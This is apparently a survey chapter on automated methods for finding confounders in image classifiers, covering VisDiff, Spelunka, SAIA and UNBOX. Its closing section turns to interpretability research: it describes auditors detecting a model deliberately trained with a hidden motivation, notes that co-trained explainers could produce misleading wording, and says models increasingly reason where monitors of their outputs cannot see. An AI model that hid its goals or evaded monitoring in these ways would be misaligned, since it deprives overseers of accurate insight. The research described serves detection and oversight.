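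Truetsch and colleagues also diluted each pair by adding similar pictures from outside set A to both sets. Accuracy held up until the added pictures made up about half of the total, then fell rapidly. The ranker checks every picture, but it can only rank what the model proposed, and the model is given only three samples of 20 pictures from each set. If a feature is in 1% of a set, the chance that at least one of those 60 pictures contains it is 45%. In one driving collection, only 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, so the chance that a sample of 60 vehicles includes one is about 0.3%.

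The ranker is still useful for removing false answers. When the researchers completely shuffled two sets together, leaving no difference between them, the version without a ranker reported the original difference in 35% of cases. It apparently recognised two kinds of picture and assigned them to different sets.

In a practical test, the program compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston. Five of its top eight descriptions concerned building work, including "people wearing work vests", and another was "people wearing t-shirts". Truetsch and colleagues found support for all eight in the data's labels or in outside sources such as temperature records. The scores for these two descriptions were only about 0.54 or 0.55. If a ranker could recognise an item of clothing perfectly, its score would be

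½ + (*p*_A − *p*_B) / 2,

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the shares of people wearing it. A score of 0.54 would then mean a difference of 8 percentage points, which someone looking through the pictures could easily miss.

### Spelunka

*Spelunka* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to study how models such as CLIP search for pictures. Given a query such as "person", the model ranks a collection by how well each picture matches. Spelunka then compares the top-ranked pictures with the whole collection to find things that are unusually common or rare at the top.

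The captioning model BLIP describes every picture, and a language model splits each caption into short items such as "smiling" or "white shirt". The program merges items with the same meaning and drops those with fewer than ten mentions. For each remaining item, it calculates the share of the top pictures' captions that mention the item, then subtracts the share for the whole collection. To check whether a difference is due to chance, the program recalculates it on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

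In a collection of faces, the model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher for the query "good". For "person", it favoured pictures matching "Asian woman" and "Asian man", by 19 and 17 points respectively. Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" search with several models on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 differences were in the same direction.

They also tested whether the items could predict which pictures a model would rank in the top 5%. They trained a classifier on each picture's similarity to the 16 items with the largest differences. It averaged 0.93 over six queries, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with about 0.79 for a method based on Domino. With only two items, the score for jewellery was 0.56. Sixteen similarities carry a lot of information about a picture whatever the phrases are, so a comparison with 16 random phrases would help show how much the choice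 of phrases contributes.

### Why a biased captioner can keep the direction

Captioning models make mistakes, and they mention some things more readily than others. Parent and colleagues prove that this need not reverse a difference. Let α be the true-positive rate, the share of pictures with a white shirt whose captions mention one. Let β be the false-positive rate, the share of pictures without a white shirt whose captions mention one anyway. If a share *p* of the pictures in a set really show a white shirt, the expected share of captions that mention one is

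α*p* + β(1 − *p*) = β + (α − β)*p*.

Subtracting this share for the whole collection from the share for the top pictures cancels the lone β:

observed difference = (α − β) · (*p*_top − *p*_all).

If α is greater than β, the observed difference has the same sign as the true one. Suppose α is 60% and β is 5%.

| | Top pictures | Whole collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a white shirt | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
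| Correct mentions | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| False mentions | 2.5% | 3.5% | −1 point |
| All mentions | 32.5% | 21.5% | 11 points |

The result is 0.55 × 20 = 11 points, which has the right direction but the wrong size. Because the factor α − β differs from item to item, an item that captions nearly always mention can rank above one that matters more to the model but that they often omit.

The equation describes averages, and small samples add error. With *k* top pictures and *n* pictures in total, the observed difference is within

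√( ½ · (1/*k* + 1/*n*) · ln(4/δ) )

of its expected value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 100 top pictures out of 2,000 and a probability of 95%, this is about 15 points, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee even the direction of the 11-point difference. The bound is cautious, and resampling can detect smaller differences.

A more serious problem is that the proof by Parent and colleagues allows the rates α and β to vary between items, but not between the top pictures and the whole collection. Suppose there are no false mentions, but the top pictures are clearer, so their captions mention 80% of white shirts, compared with 50% in the whole collection. If 30% of the people in each group wear one, the observed shares are 24% and 15%, and the program reports a difference of 9 points where none exists.

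Unequal mention rates can also reverse a real difference. Suppose shirts appear in 40% of the images at the top and 30% overall, but captions mention 50% of the shirts at the top and 80% overall. Shirts would then appear in 20% of the captions at the top and 24% overall. The rates could differ because a search model may favour pictures in which an object is large and central, and captions are more likely to mention such objects. Repeating the search on a second collection doesn't rule out unequal rates, since the same captioner could make the same errors there. Human labels for a sample from each group would show whether the rates are equal.

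### Words the captioner doesn't use

If captions never mention a feature, α and β are both zero, so the observed difference is also zero, however large the true difference is. The feature never enters the list of items. VisDiff has the same limitation, since GPT-4 can propose only what it can infer from the captions.

X-rays show how much this matters. When Shen and colleagues ran VisDiff on 57 pairs of X-ray sets, its first answer scored 1.75%. They then changed one part at a time:

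| Version | First answer | Best answer anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff with general models | 1.75% | 29% |
| With a medical captioner | 10% | 78% |
| With a medical captioner and a medical ranker | 29% | 78% |
| Full RadDiff system | 47% | 90% |

Changing the captioner put far more correct answers on the list, and changing the ranker moved more of them to the top. A better ranker alone could not have added the missing words. But someone investigating an unknown confounder may not know which specialist vocabulary is missing, and so may not know which captioner to choose.

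Replacing the language model doesn't remove this limit. In *CCDiff*, Bisht, Li and colleagues rank a shared pool of candidate concepts with a statistical method. They report matching or exceeding earlier results on VisDiffBench at more than twice the speed. But the pool comes from an existing vocabulary or a small captioning model, so it can leave out the right concept, as a fixed list could in Räz's hangar example.

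### Weather and clothing in captions

Captions describe weather and clothing much better than heatmaps do. The captions of two very different winter scenes can both contain "snowy", and a caption can include "white shirt" where a heatmap could only mark a man's torso. VisDiff's first answer scored 78% on the 37 pairs that include altered weather and times of day, and the best of its top five scored 96%. However, most of these changes affect the whole picture, and the set also includes drawings and sculptures, so the figures don't measure performance on weather alone.

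Captions can mention some features that people miss in heatmaps. One sample caption in *Spelunka* describes a man in front of "a blurry background", and background blur was the signal that heatmaps failed to reveal in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. No one has tested whether captions would mention blur often enough to expose a confounder.

Clothing style is harder to identify than single garments. Spelunka treats "tie", "suit" and "black shirt" as separate items, so someone has to recognise that together they suggest formality. It can also miss a combination. Suppose half of the people in set A wear both a hat and a scarf and the rest wear neither, while in set B half wear only a hat and half only a scarf. Each item appears in 50% of the captions in both sets, so the difference in frequency is zero for both items. A language model given whole captions might find the pattern, but the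 ranker would then have to distinguish "a hat and a scarf" from either one alone.

Short names can also leave out the relevant detail. Spelunka limits each item to two words, which is enough to name "tracks" but not to describe the view down a receding track that Bender and colleagues identified in pictures of trains.

### Differences too small to mention

*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested how well vision-language models notice small differences between two pictures, such as a change in colour, number of objects or camera position. The models received both pictures, which should be easier than comparing separate captions. People answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-5-thinking, answered 77.8%. Naming an unknown feature is more like writing a description than choosing from a list of answers, and when GPT-5-thinking had to describe a difference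 in its own words, another model judged only 43% of its descriptions correct.

In a separate test with drawn shapes, GPT-4o got more than 70% of the answers right only when an object's brightness changed by about 25%. At 5%, it did little better than guessing. A classifier could easily learn from such a small change if it were consistent across the training set.

Newer models do better. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 four-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 89.2%. Both recognised added noise every time. Grok 4.3 scored 96.4% on changes in movement or pose but recognised added noise in only 5.3% of cases. Three small models scored between 9% and 33% on changes in overall colour, noise, texture and lighting, mostly because they answered that the pictures were the same.

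These results matter for choosing a captioner because small models are cheaper to run on thousands of pictures. But every pair in Wan and colleagues' test contained a real difference, so the scores don't show how often a model would report a difference that doesn't exist.

### True differences that a classifier ignores

Even a perfect description of the difference between two sets of images may name something the classifier doesn't use. In the invented example of 1,000 trams and buses, one classifier depended on the vehicle's roof and the other partly on rain. For each classifier, a program could compare the pictures it labelled "tram" with those it labelled "bus", or compare only the trams it got right with the trams it got wrong.

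| Share of pictures showing rain | Roof classifier | Rain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures labelled "tram" | 74% | 88% |
| All pictures labelled "bus" | 26% | 12% |
| Trams labelled "tram" | 80% | 88% |
| Trams labelled "bus" | 80% | 8% |

In the first comparison, "rainy" is a correct and prominent description for both classifiers, because most trams in the collection are in the rain. Comparing only images of trams removes this correlation, and the difference disappears for the roof classifier. Even then, the rain classifier might be responding to headlights or wet streets.

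To explain how a classifier predicts race, Shen and colleagues compared X-rays it had confidently labelled White with those it had confidently labelled Asian. One of the top differences was the position of the tip of an implanted tube. But if White and Asian patients in the collection differ in this respect, the two sets will too, even if the classifier doesn't use the tube. Removing the tubes from the X-rays and running the classifier again would be a direct test.

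Dunlap and colleagues checked one of VisDiff's descriptions, which suggested that two ResNet classifiers made more mistakes on pictures with people in them. They used an object detector to find such pictures, and ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.2% on pictures with people and 70.0% on those without. This supports the description of where the errors occur, but it doesn't show that people cause them, because pictures with people may also be more cluttered or show smaller objects.

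Parent and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in one experiment by choosing at random which pictures to change. They turned half of a collection of television pictures grey and used CLIP to search the whole collection for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, which would happen about once in a million searches if colour made no difference. Because the choice was random, other differences between the two halves are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers then removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's embedding, and grey pictures returned to roughly their normal share of the results.

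## An agent that tests its own explanations

A language model can both write a description and test it if it runs as an agent, a program in which the model chooses each step, runs code and reads the results. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduced SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent. SAIA proposes a feature, generates and edits images to test it, scores its own conclusion, and tries again if the score is too low.

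SAIA builds on two earlier systems. MILAN (2021) takes the images that most strongly activate part of a network and writes a phrase for what they have in common. It runs no experiments, so the phrase may name something the network doesn't respond to. MAIA (2024), the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, runs experiments but stops once it reaches a conclusion. SAIA then checks its conclusion against new images.

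### Suits in offices

A run starts with a classifier and a concept, such as "suit". SAIA's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has no access to the classifier's internals. It writes short programs that call tools. One tool returns the classifier's score for an image, and another retrieves the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest scores. Others generate a picture from a text prompt, edit a picture from an instruction, or describe what several pictures share. One experiment might change the colour of a suit and compare the scores before and after.

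In one of Li and colleagues' examples, such experiments led SAIA to conclude that a suit detector scores suits higher in corporate settings. To test this, a second language model wrote ten prompts for suits in those settings and ten for suits elsewhere, varying the other details, and an image generator drew the pictures. If the conclusion was right, the first ten would score clearly higher. But some suits outside offices scored high and some in offices scored lower, so SAIA started another round with different explanations.

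The setting was probably a proxy for whether the wearer was a man or a woman. The only suit detectors in the paper's benchmark depend on that distinction, and an image generator may well show more men in offices than in other settings.

In another example, testing made the explanation more precise. SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores in educational settings. In the new images, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so SAIA focused the next round on children. It can run up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but it usually stops after two to four, when the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart.

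### 130 detectors with planted dependencies

Li and colleagues built 130 detectors so that they could check the agent's explanations against known answers. Each detector combines two existing networks. The first finds an object, such as a bird, and gives it a score *O*. The second checks a condition, such as whether the bird is on a beach. The detector returns *O* for a bird on a beach, a reduced score for a bird somewhere else, and a low random score if there is no bird.

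A number α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the dependency, but the paper's definition is inconsistent. It describes α as the factor by which the detector multiplies the score, and also says that a higher α means a stronger dependency. Multiplying by 0.9 would hardly change the score, yet the experiments treat 0.9 as the strong setting and 0.5 as the weaker one. The results make sense if

score = *O* when the condition holds, and (1 − α) · *O* when it doesn't.

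A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would then score 0.4 elsewhere with α = 0.5, and 0.08 with α = 0.9.

The 18 kinds of dependency are five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state, and four labels for people (female, male, young and old). The appendix lists 131 detectors, one more than the stated total:

| Dependency | Example | Detectors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or material | Red bus, wooden bench | 31 |
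| Setting | Bird on a beach | 33 |
| State of the object | Vase with flowers | 7 |
| Gender or age, following a stereotype | Apron on a woman | 30 |
| Gender or age, against the stereotype | Apron on a man | 30 |

### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues measured a description by how well it predicts a detector's behaviour. They generated ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as predicted. If eight of the first ten scored above a threshold and nine of the other ten scored below it, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 85%. A description of something irrelevant to the detector should score about 50%, whatever the threshold. For example, if 70% of the images in both sets score high, seven of the first ten and three of the other ten match the prediction, which gives 10/20.

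SAIA's average score rose each round and came close to the score of the correct descriptions. It was higher than the scores of a MILAN-style system, a MAIA-style agent, and the best of ten MAIA-style agents working separately. All scores, including those of the correct descriptions, were lower with α = 0.5. With a weak dependency, a clearly visible bird in a city can score higher than a half-hidden one on a beach.

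SAIA uses almost the same test to decide when to stop, which gives it an advantage over systems that never use it. The comparison with ten agents is fairer, because Li and colleagues also picked the best of the ten by predictiveness. They also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the planted one. With α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival. No preference would be 50%. SAIA's advantage in naming therefore looks modest, although GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right.

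### Two dependencies at once

Another ten detectors had two dependencies each. Five gave a full score only if both conditions held, for example if a bench was wooden and on a beach. For the other five, either condition was enough. The table shows how many of the planted dependencies each agent found.

| Detectors | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five "and" detectors | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
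| Five "and" detectors | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Five "or" detectors | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five "or" detectors | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA found both dependencies for four of the five "and" detectors (80%) and one of the five "or" detectors (20%). With so few detectors, one more success would raise either rate by 20 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on "or" detectors because it stops after finding one dependency. That can explain only one of the four failures, since in the other three it found neither. The logic of the experiments may be a bigger obstacle:

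| Bench | "And" detector | "Or" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | High | High |
| Metal, on a beach | Low | High |
| Wooden, in a city | Low | High |
| Metal, in a city | Low | Low |

An agent might start from a high-scoring picture of a wooden bench on a beach. Changing either the material or the setting lowers the "and" detector's score, but the "or" detector's score stays the same unless both change, so both features seem irrelevant if the agent changes only one at a time. SAIA reported that the "or" detector prefers "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which partly fits, since many park benches are wooden. Real classifiers often have several cues for the same label, as the work on race in X-rays suggests, so they may be more like the "or" detector.

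### Dependencies that run against stereotype

SAIA's descriptions also had lower predictiveness scores for detectors that reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that prefers men, though the scores still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model favours explanations that match its expectations and considers fewer of the others. This weakness matters more than its effect on the average score suggests, because people need the most help with confounders that nobody expects, like the source tag on the horse photographs.

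The image generator can also be biased. Given the prompt "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If every picture shows a man, a tie detector that depends on men will score them all alike, which hides the dependency. To test this, Li and colleagues changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency on men every time, but needed more rounds when the pictures were mostly of men. In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and changed its approach or ignored the pictures.

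### Every answer had a name

For most of the detectors, the planted condition is a piece of text, such as "a red bus", which SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, compares with the image. For the rest, it is a gender or age label from a network that classifies faces. Every correct answer therefore existed in words before SAIA started. The benchmark tests whether an agent can recover a short description, which is easier than finding words for a feature that nobody has described yet. The strip of sky around the aeroplanes would have been hard to include, because people needed several experiments to describe it well.

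SAIA's instructions made the task easier still. They state that the classifier has biases and suggest looking at settings, demographics, lighting and camera angle. They also give two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on a beach. White and beach are both among the 18 planted dependencies. Every detector in the benchmark has a dependency, so the benchmark can't measure how often SAIA would report one in a detector that has none.

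The detectors are also simpler than trained classifiers. Each has one or two conditions that switch the score between two levels, whereas a network trained on biased photographs may combine many weak, overlapping cues. The planted names may also be slightly wrong. If SigLIP recognises beaches mainly by their sand, the bird detector depends on sand, and a description that mentions sand might predict its scores better than the planted name.

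A harder benchmark would use classifiers trained on biased photographs, some with confounders that are hard to describe, such as one camera's colour processing, and some with no planted confounder.

### Checking a description with generated images

This kind of automatic verification is an advance on captions because it includes the classifier in the test. But the 20 images SAIA uses to check a conclusion are all new pictures rather than counterfactual images, so the two sets may differ in more than the described feature. Varying the other details helps only if they vary in the same way in both sets.

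Suppose a tie detector responds only to ties worn by men, and an agent proposes the description "ties in offices". The generator draws men wearing the ties in nine of ten office pictures and four of ten picnic pictures. The description is therefore correct for nine office pictures and six picnic pictures, a predictiveness score of 75%, although the setting makes no difference. A user who saw only the score might accept the wrong name. Changing the wearer in each picture while keeping the office would expose the mistake, and SAIA can make such edits in its earlier experiments.

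However, its editing tool and generator both take instructions in words, so neither can make a controlled change that nobody can describe. StylEx avoids this limit by changing the numbers inside a generator and leaving the description to people. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also works with the internal features of a StyleGAN generator. Its program, Detect, found that two networks with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features, one on broad, low-level cues and the other on finer details. SpRAy did not reliably find these features, especially when they occurred together with the object. The paper acknowledges that Detect may misjudge a feature if the generator does not keep it separate from others.

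### CLIP and a pedestrian detector

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars. They then chose real photographs with and without each feature SAIA had reported, to check that the result held outside generated images. These are the average scores:

| Model and concept | Reported feature | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
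|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but on real photographs they are smaller for CLIP and much larger for YOLOv8. For a third CLIP concept, "wine glass", the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. The pedestrian result could matter for safety, since people also cross where there is no crossing. But Li and colleagues selected these photographs instead of editing them, so the difference could also arise because people at crossings are closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars.

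It is less clear whether a classroom is a confounder for "teacher", because a portrait of a teacher without a classroom could be a portrait of anyone. Li and colleagues leave such judgements to the model's users.

### Searching with nothing but probabilities

SAIA needs a collection of real images to start from. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe a search that needs only a classifier's output probabilities, which suits commercial models whose makers reveal nothing else. The program starts with a general prompt such as "a picture of a bird", generates an image and reads the probability *s* that the classifier gives to the chosen class. It then computes two numbers,

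trend = *s* − *s̄* and intensity = max(0, τ − *s*),

where *s̄* is a running average of earlier probabilities and τ is a target. If the average is 0.30, the target 0.90 and the new probability 0.45, the trend is 0.15 and the intensity is 0.45. The program turns these numbers into a short instruction, for example to keep going with small changes or to try a different subject. One language model suggests how to follow it and another rewrites the prompt. The search can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or just over four hours per class.

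When a prompt does well, UNBOX also generates an image from each of its meaningful words alone and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. This can preserve several features of one class, such as huskies, snow and winter clothing for "dog sled".

On Waterbirds, where the background is the confounder, a vision-language model described the generated images that scored high. The most frequent descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues count both as signs of the background bias, but someone who didn't know about the bias might not infer "land background" from "branch". The generator may also draw most small birds on branches, even if branches don't raise the classifier's score. Describing the low-scoring images too would show whether branches are more common in the high-scoring ones.

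The descriptions were still good enough to help repair the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier, which then scored 88.6% on its worst group. This repair requires the training images, so an outsider with access only to probabilities could not do it.

In another test, they measured how similar the words were to the name of the class. For a ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and CLIPDissect, a method that uses the network's internals and a set of images, scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIPDissect 0.27. These scores are a poor measure of how well a method finds confounders, because words that describe the object raise the score and words such as "snow" for "dog sled" lower it, even if the classifier relies on snow.

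*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks inside a vision transformer. It maps the connections between concepts in the network, uses their strength to measure reliance, and compares that strength with how often the concepts occur together. Its examples are "freight car" and "hummingbird", classes in which people had already found confounders by reviewing features. No agent does the testing, and a strong connection still needs to be checked with altered images.

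SAIA's language model was already old by late 2026, and a newer one might propose better explanations or change two features together in its tests. SAIA would still depend on the image generator, and a higher score on the same benchmark would still only measure how well it explains features that have names.

### Translating the inside of a language model into text

For language models, researchers have tried to translate internal activity directly into words, without running experiments. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

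Like SAIA's generated images, the reconstruction checks a description without a human judge. But it checks only that the description contains the right information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being understandable or faithful. Because the two copies learn together, they could in principle develop wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a reader. The explanations became more informative during training, but they sometimes contain invented details. One wrongly reported that the original text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

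Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had these translations, compared with less than 3% when they had other tools.

Because the texts can be wrong, Anthropic reads them for general themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods before fully trusting them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic explains why his team still wants to look inside models. People may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes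 that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.
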